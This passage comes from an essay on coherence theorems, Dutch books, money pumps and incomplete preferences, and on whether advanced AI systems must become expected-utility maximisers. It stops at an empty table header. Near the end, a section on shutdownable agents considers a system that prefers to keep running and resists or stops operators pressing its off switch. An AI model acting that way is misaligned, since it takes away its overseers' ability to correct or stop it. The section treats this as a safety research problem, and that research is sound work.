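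Another version covers changes of belief. Suppose, with figures from Talbott (2001), that an agent thinks rain has a probability of 0.2 and that, if it rains, the train will be late with a probability of 0.5. But if it does see rain, it will raise the second figure to 0.6, although it has learned nothing except that it is raining. A bookmaker who knows this makes three trades:

1. He sells the agent a ticket for $0.02 that pays $0.10 if it rains.
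2. He buys from the agent, for $0.50, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and the train is late, with a refund if it stays dry.
3. If it rains, he sells the agent a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the train is late.

If the day is dry, the agent loses two cents. If it rains and the train is on time, the agent makes 0.08 + 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.02. If it rains and the train is late, it makes 0.08 − 0.50 + 0.40 = −0.02. The agent can avoid this sure loss only by keeping its earlier probability of lateness given rain, an updating rule philosophers call *conditionalisation*.

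The bookmaker needs to know in advance how the agent will change its mind. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with noticing, in 1967, that even if an agent doesn't update by conditionalization, no set of bets based on its new credences alone can guarantee it a loss, provided that these credences obey the rules of probability. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* extends the Dutch book theorem for conditionalization to many cases where the agent had given the evidence a probability of zero, and proves that only one rule for updating avoids a sure loss in them.

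None of these results constrains what the agent wants, so someone could price every rain ticket perfectly and still have circular preferences among pizza toppings. The word "coherence" may have encouraged the confusion, because in this literature it describes credences. The philosopher Hajek calls an agent's credences incoherent if some set of bets at the agent's own prices guarantees a net loss.

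Dutch book arguments also assume something about the agent's preferences, but too little to establish that it has a utility function. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) divides each argument into three premises, only one of which is a theorem. The other two are that having a credence is linked to being willing to bet at a certain price, and that anyone open to a guaranteed loss has gone wrong. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, observes that arguments from representation theorems also depend on connecting beliefs with preferences.

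### Wald's theorem, worked in two states

The complete class theorem comes closest to what the defence needs. A *state* is a way the world might be, and each rule for choosing an action has an average payoff in each state. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The theorem's finite version is that, with a limited number of states and rules, a rule is undominated if and only if it maximises expected payoff for some set of probabilities that gives every state a probability above zero.

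Suppose a farmer must choose whether to plant rice, millet or potatoes without knowing whether the year will be wet or dry. Written as (wet, dry) pairs, the payoffs are (6, 0) for rice, (0, 6) for millet and (2, 2) for potatoes.

Neither rice nor millet dominates potatoes, because each does worse than potatoes in one kind of year. But the farmer could toss a fair coin and sow rice on heads and millet on tails. The average payoff is then 3 in either kind of year, so the mixture dominates potatoes. The theorem implies that no probabilities can make potatoes the best choice. If the probability of a wet year is *p*, the expected payoff is 6*p* for rice and 6(1 − *p*) for millet. At least one of these is always 3 or more, and potatoes never give more than 2.

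Now suppose a better variety of potato has payoffs (4, 4). A mixture that sows rice with probability *r* gives 6*r* in a wet year and 6(1 − *r*) in a dry one, which add up to 6. Matching potatoes in both kinds of year would take a total of at least 8, so potatoes are undominated. Some probability of a wet year should therefore make them the best choice. Potatoes do at least as well as rice when 4 ≥ 6*p*, or *p* ≤ 2/3, and at least as well as millet when 4 ≥ 6(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 1/3. The farmer who sows them acts as if the probability of a wet year lay between 1/3 and 2/3, even if he has never thought about it.

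The general proof works in the same way. Each rule is a point on a graph, with its payoff in a wet year on one axis and its payoff in a dry year on the other. All the farmer's options, including the mixtures, lie on or below the line where the two payoffs add up to 8, and every point that would dominate potatoes lies above it. The line weights the two years equally, and those weights are the probabilities, 1/2 and 1/2. With more states, the line becomes a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions. Every state needs a probability above zero, because a farmer certain of a wet year would have no reason to choose a rice that pays (6, 1) over one that pays (6, 0), although the first dominates the second. In infinite problems the theorem needs further conditions, and some undominated rules correspond only to a limit of a sequence of probabilities.

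So there is a theorem that goes from avoiding dominated choices to maximising expected utility, but it takes the payoffs as given. It supplies the farmer with probabilities only because somebody has already written down how much he values each crop in each year. EJT makes this point in terms of the axioms. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences lack either property.

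The case against the poorer potatoes also assumes that the farmer's numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which already include his attitude to risk when the chances are known. It compares a sure 2 with an even chance of 6 or 0. If the numbers were pounds, a farmer who would starve on nothing could reasonably take the sure £2 and be no worse off by his own standards. The theorem would also be false without the coin, because potatoes at (2, 2) would then be undominated but not the best choice for any probabilities.

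The loss in Wald's theorem is also milder than the loss in a Dutch book. The farmer who sows the poorer potatoes does worse on average, in each kind of year, than if he had tossed the coin. But he gets 2 every year, whereas tossing the coin might have left him with nothing, and nobody can be sure of taking anything from him.

### What is missing, and where Omohundro's derivation fails

Here is how the results compare.

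| Theorem | What it assumes | What follows | Are there losses in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | The four axioms, for gambles with known chances | A utility function represents the preferences | No |
| Savage | Axioms on preferences between acts with uncertain results | Utilities and probabilities represent the preferences | No |
| Bolker and Jeffrey | Axioms on preferences between propositions | Utilities and probabilities do so, but not uniquely | No |
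| Cox | Conditions on degrees of belief | The beliefs are probabilities on some scale | No |
| Dutch book, for credences | The agent bets at prices that match its credences | It avoids a sure loss only if the credences are probabilities | Yes |
| Dutch book, for updating | The same, and the bookmaker knows how the agent will update | It avoids a sure loss only by conditionalising | Yes |
| Wald | Payoffs for every rule in every state | Undominated rules maximise expected payoff for some probabilities | Yes |

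The theorems that yield a utility function do not involve losses, and those that involve losses either yield no utility function or assume one from the start. Their conclusions cannot simply be combined. For example, an agent that meets the conditions of both the Dutch book theorems and Cox's theorem has coherent probabilities but may still have no utilities.

EJT distinguishes theorems from *money-pump arguments*, which are meant to show that an agent who violates a particular axiom will accept trades that leave it worse off. Philosophers have constructed these arguments for decades, usually to show that rationality requires the axiom. Writers on AI instead use them to argue that advanced systems will in fact satisfy it. Both uses depend on assumptions about how agents behave in a sequence of trades, and those assumptions might be false.

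In a 2007 paper, Omohundro wrote that he had derived von Neumann's theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms", which would be more than a money-pump argument. EJT finds two errors in the derivation.

First, Omohundro overlooks completeness. His traveller who drives in circles shows at most that an agent should not have cyclic preferences, and preferences can lack cycles without being transitive. For example, a traveller who prefers New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, but is indifferent between New York and Memphis, has no cycle but violates transitivity. Omohundro also assumes that a transitive ranking must rank every pair. But "is an ancestor of" is transitive, and neither of two sisters is an ancestor of the other.

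One commenter on the post showed that the indifferent traveller can lose money too. She starts in Memphis and pays $1 to move to Chicago, then $1 to move to New York. Somebody then offers her $1 to go back to Memphis. Since she likes the two cities equally, she accepts, and is back where she began with $1 less. EJT accepted this, but noted that it leaves out a traveller with a *preferential gap* between New York and Memphis, meaning that she prefers neither city and would still prefer neither if one were made slightly better. She may turn down the dollar. So the commenter's argument works only for agents whose preferences are already complete.

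The second error is that Omohundro overlooks continuity. He described his argument about gambles as a simpler variant of one that Green published in 1987. According to EJT, Green assumed all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except independence, and claimed to have given independence only "a qualified bolstering". The assumptions are easy to miss in the example of the bookmaker and the coin toss, because its agent has a price for each object and for the toss. An agent that couldn't compare an object with money, or that refused to risk the object for any sum, would have no price for it. The example therefore assumes completeness and continuity, the two axioms that the derivation omits.

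### Always paying a penny

A separate problem is that the best argument for continuity doesn't end in a sure loss. Bales explains this with an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B than take even the smallest risk of C to get A.

For example, a system that runs a power station might rather shut it down than accept any chance of a leak. Let A be a year at full output without a leak, B a year shut down without a leak, and C a leak. Let A⁻ be A with one penny less, and suppose that the system prefers A to A⁻ and A⁻ to B. It prefers B to any gamble between A and C, so by transitivity it prefers A⁻ to any such gamble. It will therefore pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of a leak, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller risk, although the benefit shrinks towards nothing.

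Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The system has paid for something it cares about and has not suffered a guaranteed loss. This distinction also explains an apparent disagreement about the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps. EJT says the book contains a money-pump argument for all four axioms, while Bales, citing the same book, holds that nobody has produced an exploitability argument for continuity. The book's argument for continuity is the one with the penny, so whether it counts depends on whether a money pump must end in a sure loss.

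Bales doubts that advanced systems will avoid quasi-exploitation as well. A system designed to promote wellbeing might assign disvalue in proportion to the number of people who suffer, and so assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. It would then pay some fixed price to reduce the chance of this by any amount, however small. Such a system would not be easy to cheat, either. If a stranger asked it for £100 and promised an infinite benefit, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether some other use of £100 had a better chance of bringing about something infinitely good.

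Another reply is to drop the continuity axiom. Mathematicians have had models of agents without continuity since the 1950s. In the simplest kind, each outcome has a list of utilities, and the agent uses each utility only to break ties on the ones before it. The power station system might compare options by the expected number of leaks, and consider money only to break ties. It would satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but violate continuity. Bales notes that there are models without continuity or completeness, but worries that assumptions this weak might tell us little about what a system will do. His third suggestion is to keep continuity as a simplification, while accepting that nobody has shown that real systems must satisfy it.

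The lack of a sure loss here weakens the defence only slightly. A system that maximises the first item on a list and then the second is still maximising, and in practice it may behave just like an ordinary maximiser. Almost every action slightly changes the chance of a leak, so the second item would seldom affect the system's choices. The fact that such a system violates continuity should do little to reassure someone worried about systems that pursue goals relentlessly.

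### Is the dispute only about a word?

Many of the comments under EJT's post objected to its title, *There are no coherence theorems*. One commenter used "coherence theorem" loosely to mean any proof that an agent which follows certain principles will have a certain property. By that definition, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem qualifies. The commenter added that theorems with assumptions are still theorems, and compared the title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and his result is still a theorem even though some voting methods fall outside its assumptions.

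This is a fair complaint about the title, but another commenter used the same comparison to argue the other side. If somebody cited Arrow's theorem to argue that all elections must be badly flawed, it would be reasonable to ask whether its assumptions apply to approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable without ranking them. The defence uses the coherence theorems in this way, to predict what future AI systems will be like.

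EJT made a similar reply to someone who preferred Arbital's definition, on which a coherence theorem shows that an agent must look consistent in some way or suffer some penalty. One theorem that fits this definition shows that an agent's credences must be probabilities or it can lose money for certain, but it doesn't show that the agent has utilities. Another shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or violate an axiom, but the agent need not care about violating an axiom. The defence needs a theorem showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or be liable to follow a dominated strategy, and no cited theorem has that form.

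The commenter also doubted that anyone had made so strong a claim, since a very capable AI could obviously violate the axioms in some trivial matter that never came up. EJT replied that he was disputing a weaker claim, that the theorems show there is *some* possible situation in which an agent that violates the axioms would do worse by its own standards. His appendix quotes fourteen papers and posts, and several make this claim, including one written to argue that coherence does not lead to goal-directed behaviour. The misreading was therefore common among critics of the argument as well as its supporters.

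Yudkowsky accepted for the sake of argument that Wald's complete class theorem needs complete and transitive preferences, and he offered an argument for each. An agent with circular preferences will pay to go round the circle. An agent that can't compare two goods will have no objection to swapping them, so an opponent can swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump. He argued that these two steps, combined with Wald's theorem, give at least one coherence theorem.

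This is the best attempt to fill the gap, but it has three weaknesses. Its first step rules out cycles but not every failure of transitivity. Its second step assumes that an agent with no preference will accept any swap, but EJT maintains that such an agent can protect itself by remembering which options it has turned down. Finally, even complete and transitive preferences provide only a ranking, while Wald's theorem needs payoffs that can meaningfully be averaged, as the example of the farmer's coin showed. To get those, Yudkowsky would also need independence and something like continuity.

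He pressed for a concrete example of an agent that is incoherent and yet undominated, and suggested that the objection amounted to pointing at a rock, which has no preferences and so cannot do badly by them. EJT replied that a rock is the wrong example, because it can be described as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. His example was an agent, as powerful as anyone likes, that prefers A to A⁻ but has a preferential gap between each of these and B. Wald's proof fails for this agent at its first step. Without completeness, we cannot assign a single number to each outcome, so we cannot plot the points, draw a line between the farmer's options and the better ones, or read probabilities off that line.

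Some commenters still thought that the theorems hint at something true. One suggested that expected-utility maximisers may be a simple and natural kind of agent, and that anyone who tries to build the most powerful agent possible will probably get something close to one. EJT agreed that this could well be right. He mainly wanted to refute the idea that if people built a powerful agent of some other kind, the theorems and money pumps would make it likely to become a maximiser later.

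That disagreement depends mostly on completeness. EJT points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent could leave some options unranked without losing anything, those arguments wouldn't apply to it either.

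## Can an agent that cannot compare all its options avoid being exploited?

Savage's theorem assumes complete preferences, but he denied that rationality requires them, as did several later theorists, according to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009). An agent may fail to compare two things because their properties are unclear, it has too little time, or the comparison would take too much computation. The paper also notes that people have often defended the completeness axiom on the ground that "people, in the end, make choices". The axiom looks especially hard to dispute if preferences are only dispositions to choose. An agent that faces two options has to do something, and if it doesn't reliably take either one, it seems to be indifferent between them.

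### Testing for a gap

An agent that chooses arbitrarily between two options may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. EJT tells these apart by slightly improving one option. Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots that each hold ten $1 bills. If somebody adds a dollar to one pot, the agent will prefer that pot, and if somebody removes a dollar instead, it will prefer the other. Any change, however small, gives the agent a preference, so it was indifferent between the original pots.

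Now suppose the options are a Fabergé egg and the agent's long-lost wedding album. Again it prefers neither. But if the egg comes with an extra dollar, the agent may still prefer neither, because the dollar doesn't determine how the egg compares with the album. In that case the agent has a preferential gap between them.

The difference can show up in behaviour. The agent might always take the egg with a dollar over the egg alone, but pick arbitrarily whenever the album is one of the two options. No utility function fits these choices, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, while the egg with a dollar would need a higher utility than the egg alone.

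Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, thinks completeness has no practical content without some test that distinguishes a preferential gap from indifference. If we relabelled all of an expected-utility maximiser's indifferences as gaps, it would be no easier to exploit than before. He therefore stipulates that a gap must survive at least some small worsening of an option. He also reports an example from the economist Robert Aumann, in which someone prefers cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the gamble if coffee is unlikely. The preference need not flip at an exact probability, because there may be a range of probabilities over which the person has no preference and a slightly better chance of tea makes no difference.

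Gustafsson believes that rationality rules out gaps in an agent's preferences, and he doesn't think this requirement is too demanding for a limited mind. A calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum, because it has a method for adding them. Similarly, an agent with complete preferences needs only a method for ranking any two options when it compares them. This answers the objection that nobody could form preferences about everything in advance. It doesn't show that every capable system has such a method, or would lose anything by lacking one.

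### Two trades that lose a dollar

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against gaps in 1997, and Gustafsson develops it. Let A be the egg, A⁻ the egg less a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A⁻ and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It starts with the egg and knows in advance that a dealer will make two offers:

1. The dealer offers the album for the egg.
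2. If the agent accepts, the dealer offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar.

The agent has no objection to either trade, so it might make both. It would then have the egg and one dollar less than if it had not traded.

This is how Yudkowsky proposed to deal with agents that can't compare two goods, but it is weaker than the pump against circular preferences. The diner who traded pizza toppings in a circle preferred every swap he made, whereas the egg owner's preferences don't require her to make either trade. Gustafsson calls such a pump *non-forcing* and concedes that it would make a poor swindle. The owner may well refuse the second offer, and then the dealer has exchanged an album for an egg.

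Still, a system that avoids pointless losses only by luck hardly seems competent. An agent with gaps in its preferences needs a way to rule out the bad sequence without forming a preference between the egg and the album.

### Remembering what one turned down

EJT proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg for the album, it will not trade the album for the egg less a dollar. Keeping the album doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar. EJT argues that this policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness, since any such pump must leave the agent with something it likes less than an option it turned down.

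The policy would be a doubtful remedy if it sometimes required the agent to take the worse of two available options. EJT proves that the policy never does this if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices and allow for them earlier. He defends the last two assumptions by pointing out that an agent that loses through ignorance or poor reasoning has not shown any fault in its preferences.

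The proof considers an agent that can either take A now or go on to a choice between B and C.

- Suppose that it goes on. It foresaw the later choice, so at least one of B and C must be no worse than A. Otherwise it would have taken A.
- Suppose also that the policy then makes it act against a preference. This means that one of the options, say B, is worse than A, so that the policy requires C, although the agent prefers B to C.
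- The agent therefore prefers A to B and B to C. By transitivity it prefers A to C. Both of the later options are then worse than A, which contradicts the first step.

EJT says that the proof extends easily to longer sequences.

Following the policy takes memory. An agent that forgets which options it has turned down loses its protection against exploitation, while an expected-utility maximiser needs only the utilities of the options in front of it. But the agent may not need to remember much. Since strict preference is transitive, it can forget any rejected option that it likes less than another rejected option. Someone who has turned down both the egg and the egg less a dollar need only remember the egg. The agent has to remember many options only if it rejects many that it can't compare with one another. So limited memory gives some reason to expect complete preferences, but a weak one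 for any system that can keep a record of its decisions.

### Gustafsson's forcing version

Gustafsson has a stronger argument, in which the agent's preferences and some principles of rationality compel it to lose. It begins with the two trades above. He holds that making both is irrational, because the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices must be irrational. He argues that it can't be the second, because by then the agent can no longer have the egg without the fee, and it has no preference between the two options that remain. So the first choice, giving up the egg, must be irrational. Since whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do afterwards, giving up the egg was irrational even if the agent goes on to keep the album.

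This gives a rule of caution. An agent should not give up something for a later choice between a worse version of it and an alternative that the agent doesn't prefer to that worse version. A cautious agent would refuse the dealer's first offer and be safe, but a more patient dealer can take advantage of its caution. He now makes up to four offers to the owner of the egg, and the dealings end as soon as she accepts one:

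1. She pays $1 and keeps the egg.
2. She pays $2 and keeps the egg.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg and pays nothing. Suppose she still has no preference between the egg and the album when one of them comes with a loss of a dollar or two. She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where she might either keep the egg or take the album less $1. Refusing the third offer could thus leave her with the album less $1 when she could have had the album for nothing, so if she is cautious she will accept it. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she might take either. Refusing the first offer could then leave her with the egg less $2, and could not get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1, so she pays the dollar. Gustafsson adds that a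 dealer could combine many such rounds and demand a large sum at the start.

Gustafsson lists ten assumptions behind the argument. The one that matters most here is *Decision-Tree Separability*, the assumption that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Without it, the reasoning fails at the fourth offer. An owner who follows EJT's policy has just turned down the album when it was free, so she won't accept the album less a dollar and will keep the egg. Since she knows this, she can safely refuse the earlier offers, and she ends up with either the egg or the album without paying for it.

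Gustafsson defends separability by comparing the lost option to a sunk cost. The egg without the fee is no longer available, so he argues that it shouldn't affect a choice between the options that remain. He recognises that an agent certain to break the tie in favour of the album could safely give up the egg, and that only separability rules out this reply.

The egg owner's case differs somewhat from sunk costs. A person who sits through a bad film because he has paid for the ticket lets the past override what he now wants. The egg owner has no present preference to override, and by her own standards she loses nothing by letting the past decide. Gustafsson could answer that it still isn't *irrational* for her to decide some other way, and this may be true. But the defence of AI risk depends on a prediction about how machines will behave. As EJT observes, this defence would have to assume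 that the choices of advanced systems never depend on options they can no longer reach, and a system that followed his policy would be a counterexample. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* also identifies separability as the critical assumption.

The two projects also differ in how much the dealer's existence matters. For Gustafsson, preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely, and he does not claim that having rational preferences is useful. Someone who expects AI systems to stop having gaps in their preferences because gaps lead to losses has to show that such situations arise often enough to matter.

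### A committee that shares a pizza

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed another model of preference gaps in his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* He argued that financial markets need not have a utility function. A market of utility-maximising traders may be impossible to exploit, even though the trades it will accept can depend on what it already holds. He proposed that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be thought of as a committee of utility maximisers, or *subagents*, each of which can veto a trade.

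The committee trades only when it strictly prefers the new option to what it has. If it owned the egg, it would never swap it for the album, so the dealer's two-step trick would fail. But EJT noticed that the committee does badly when the dealer is generous. Suppose he offers the album for the egg, and will then offer the egg and an extra dollar for the album. The committee rejects the first trade and keeps the egg, although it could have had the egg and a dollar.

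Wentworth later abandoned the claim that such a system avoids dominated strategies. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine sharing a pizza that strangers offer to swap for others. Either of them can veto a trade. Their utilities are as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
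| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John will veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even when they could reach pepperoni through anchovy. They would do better with a contract in which John promises to allow the change to anchovy and, in return, David promises to allow the change from anchovy to pepperoni.

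If one of these opportunities came up more often than the other, the contract might be unfair to one of them. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having each promise take effect with a certain probability. For example, suppose that on 20% of evenings the pair hold mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on another 40% they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If John's promise always takes effect and David's takes effect half the time, they switch from mushroom to anchovy on 20% of evenings and from anchovy to pepperoni on another 20%. They eat anchovy as often as before, but the share of evenings with pepperoni rises by 20 percentage points and the share with mushroom falls by 20. Each gains an average of 0.2 units of utility an evening.

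The general claim is that a system can gain by committing itself to more complete preferences whenever it prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. It can keep doing so until a utility function describes its preferences. If this is right, gaps are unstable in any system that can make commitments or modify itself.

EJT replies that the contract improves on only one way of handling gaps, in which the committee judges each trade separately without looking ahead. He suggests a different rule, named Caprice after a similar rule for agents with several probability functions. The agent considers whole sequences of trades and rules out any sequence if another available one is at least as good according to every member of the committee and better according to at least one. It then picks arbitrarily from those that remain. If David and John followed this rule and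 saw that pepperoni would be on offer later, they would accept anchovy to get it. They would get the benefit of the contract without making one, and they would still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

EJT therefore argues that the money pump gives an agent no reason to change its preferences, whether or not it foresees the trades. An agent that foresees them can use Caprice to avoid a loss. One that doesn't may miss out on the pepperoni, but it won't know that it has missed anything.

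Wentworth answered that an agent may have to choose before it knows which offers it will get later. For example, David and John may have to decide about anchovy before they find out whether anybody will offer them pepperoni. He thinks small decision trees with every branch known are a poor model of real environments, and that rules like Caprice rely on this weakness. EJT replied that the agent can treat its uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose there is an even chance that the pepperoni offer will come, and the agent would accept it with probability *p*. Taking anchovy now then amounts to a gamble with a 0.5*p* chance of pepperoni and anchovy otherwise. The agent compares this gamble with mushroom and takes whichever it prefers. If it prefers neither, it can take either without following a dominated strategy.

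This seems a good answer for an agent that does its own planning. The contract argument is stronger when someone else does the planning, such as a designer who can look ahead and sets the preferences of a system that can't.

EJT accepts that a far-sighted designer may sometimes want to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but notes that the benefit depends on which offers are likely. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Half the time, an agent that chose B could later swap it for a better version of A, and half the time an agent that chose A could later swap it for a better version of B. The agent misses out if it takes A in the first case or B in the second, so its probability of missing out is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5. Committing the agent to A or to B changes *p* but not this probability. If the cases have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, always choosing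 B reduces the risk to 0.4, and reducing it further takes foresight. A designer may also want to keep the gaps in the agent's preferences, so this version of the argument no longer shows that a system must become a maximiser to avoid losing by its own standards.

### Do the gaps close by themselves?

Another objection is that the policy protects the agent by gradually completing its preferences. After swapping the egg for the album, the owner refuses the egg less a dollar, just as someone who preferred the album would. A commenter under Wentworth and Lorell's post suggested that each such decision adds a preference, so the agent still completes its preferences, only lazily. EJT agreed that the agent moves in this direction, but said its preferences would become complete only after it had faced a sufficiently wide range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

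Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls an agent *invulnerable* if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and picks any that was not previously worse than another of them. Petersen proves that this makes agents with gaps in their preferences invulnerable, whether they reconsider their plans at every step or reason backwards from their later choices. The results cover uncertain outcomes. For agents that reconsider at every step, they exclude situations in which the agent's own later plans affect how likely an event is, but the same restriction applies to agents with complete preferences. The results don't require full transitivity, only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it strictly prefers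 each option to the next.

Petersen uses the term *trammelling* for the worry that the gaps in an agent's preferences will close. He answers that an agent that knows which choices may lie ahead picks a whole plan, and that carrying out an arbitrary choice is not the same as having a preference. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water might stand five metres from each. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict that it will end up there, even though it could just as well have set off towards the water.

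Sometimes the agent faces an option it had never considered. The egg owner might take the album and only then learn that she can have the egg back for a dollar. The rule now requires her to refuse, which settles a choice between two things she can't compare. Petersen shows that this never happens if later choices involve only outcomes she already knew about. If new outcomes do appear, some choices always remain open. Suppose the options fall into classes, such as versions of the egg and versions of the album, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. Then its choice stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes.

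Wentworth was not persuaded. In his view, an agent that picks a plan and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete has been trammelled at the start, even though nobody could have predicted which plan it would pick.

The argument behind Wald's theorem supports him. Suppose a committee evaluates every plan by the expected utility it gives each member. Each plan is then a point on a graph, as in the farmer's case, but with David's and John's utilities on the axes instead of the wet and dry years. If the committee can also randomise between plans, any undominated plan maximises some weighted average of the two utilities. The pizza contract corresponds to a weight of 2/3 on David and 1/3 on John. With these weights, anchovy and pepperoni both score 7/3, and mushroom scores 4/3. A single diner with those utilities would always give up mushroom for anchovy, and would not mind swapping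 anchovy for pepperoni half the time. So avoiding dominated plans brings back a utility function, but only for one agent carrying out one plan. The weights are not fixed until the agent chooses its plan, and a copy of the agent, or the same agent starting again, might choose differently.

This may be relevant to Bales's suspicion, which he states without defending, that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model behaviour. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) mentions a relevant contrast between preferences as psychological states, which are naturally incomplete, and preferences as revealed by choices, which are not. Bales could well be right about a single run of choices, because an observer can usually find a utility function that fits one run. But if the agent started afresh many times, its arbitrary choices between the egg, the egg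 with a dollar and the album would fit no single utility function. Knowing that a system will act like some maximiser, without knowing which one, is also not much help in predicting what it will do.

### Gaps as a safety measure

EJT has a practical reason to care whether preferential gaps can persist, since he wants to build them into AI systems so that the systems will accept being shut down. A system that prefers to keep running has a reason to stop people from pressing the off switch, and one that prefers to be off has a reason to get them to press it. Indifference wouldn't reliably solve this, because any small advantage to staying on would lead the system to resist shutdown, just as the extra dollar decided the choice between the two pots. If the system instead has a preferential gap between being shut down early and being shut down late, a small advantage to either need not make it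 prefer that one.

He first proposed this in a 2023 contest entry, and a newer version appeared in September 2025 as *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". Such a system can prefer one way of spending a given length of time to another, so it can still do useful work, but it has no preference between histories that end at different times.

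Wentworth's objection to Petersen applies here too. If the system starts by arbitrarily picking a plan in which nobody presses the switch, and then behaves like a maximiser committed to that plan, it might stop its operators from pressing the switch. He argues that the system's behaviour once it is running is what matters for shutdown, so it doesn't help that the system could have picked another plan at the start. EJT conceded in 2023 that gaps might be hard to instil by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to improve its score, and that he was still working out how serious this obstacle was.

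## Does avoiding loss require the independence axiom?

An agent that can compare all its options may still violate independence, the axiom that a preference between two gambles stays the same when we mix each, in the same proportion, with a third. Many people violate it. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953, and Yudkowsky adapts it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He offers two pairs of gambles:

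- **1A:** $1 million for certain.
- **1B:** a 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.
- **2A:** a 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- **2B:** a 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Most people choose 1A from the first pair and 2B from the second. No utility function fits both choices. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers 1A to 1B must have utilities such that

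U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m) + 0.1 × U($0).

Halving both sides and adding 0.5 × U($0) to each gives

0.5 × U($1m) + 0.5 × U($0) > 0.45 × U($5m) + 0.55 × U($0).

The left side is now the expected utility of 2A and the right side that of 2B, so this person must prefer 2A as well. Valuing the first million far more than the next four doesn't explain the common choice of 1A and 2B, because the proof works for any utilities. Yudkowsky advises asking whether another $4 million would improve one's life at least a ninth as much as the first million, then choosing B both times if it would and A both times if it wouldn't.

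The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that might leave the player with nothing. Yudkowsky uses this to describe how to extract money from anyone with the common preferences.

### Three ways to play with a switch

A dealer shows a player a switch that is set to A. In a minute he will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets gamble 1A or 1B, depending on whether the switch is set to A or B.

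Before the toss, the player in effect holds 2A. She prefers 2B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails, so she now holds 1B. She prefers 1A, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. She has paid two cents to end up where she began. If the coin had landed heads, she would have lost one cent. Leaving the switch alone would have been better in either case, so her strategy was dominated.

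Yudkowsky treats this as an instance of his general claim about dominated strategies, but the player never thinks ahead. The philosopher Edward McClennen, in a 1990 book, contrasted three kinds of chooser, and they play the game differently:

- A *naive* chooser takes whatever it prefers at each moment and ignores what it will do later.
- A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its own later choices and does the best it can in light of them.
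- A *resolute* chooser compares complete plans at the start, picks the one it likes most and carries it out, even if it would have chosen differently without the plan.

The player who lost two cents was naive. A sophisticated player reasons that if she moves the switch to B and the coin lands tails, she will pay to move it back, so her first penny would buy nothing. She leaves the switch at A and keeps her money, although she would have paid a penny for 2B. A resolute player pays one penny and refuses to touch the switch after tails, so she gets 2B, the gamble she wanted, at a price she was willing to pay. She may regret it if she wins nothing, but she had a 45% chance of $5 million, so she did not take a sure loss.

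*Money-Pump Arguments* contains a pump that works even against the sophisticated player. Adapted to this game, the pump starts with the switch at B. Before the toss, the dealer offers to lock it there for a penny. If she declines and the coin lands tails, he will offer to move the switch to A for free. She knows that she would accept the second offer, so declining the lock would in effect give her 2A. She prefers 2B less a penny to 2A, so she buys the lock. She has paid for a gamble that she could have kept for free by refusing both offers.

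| Player | Switch starts at A, a penny to move it | Switch starts at B, a penny to lock it |
|---|---|---|
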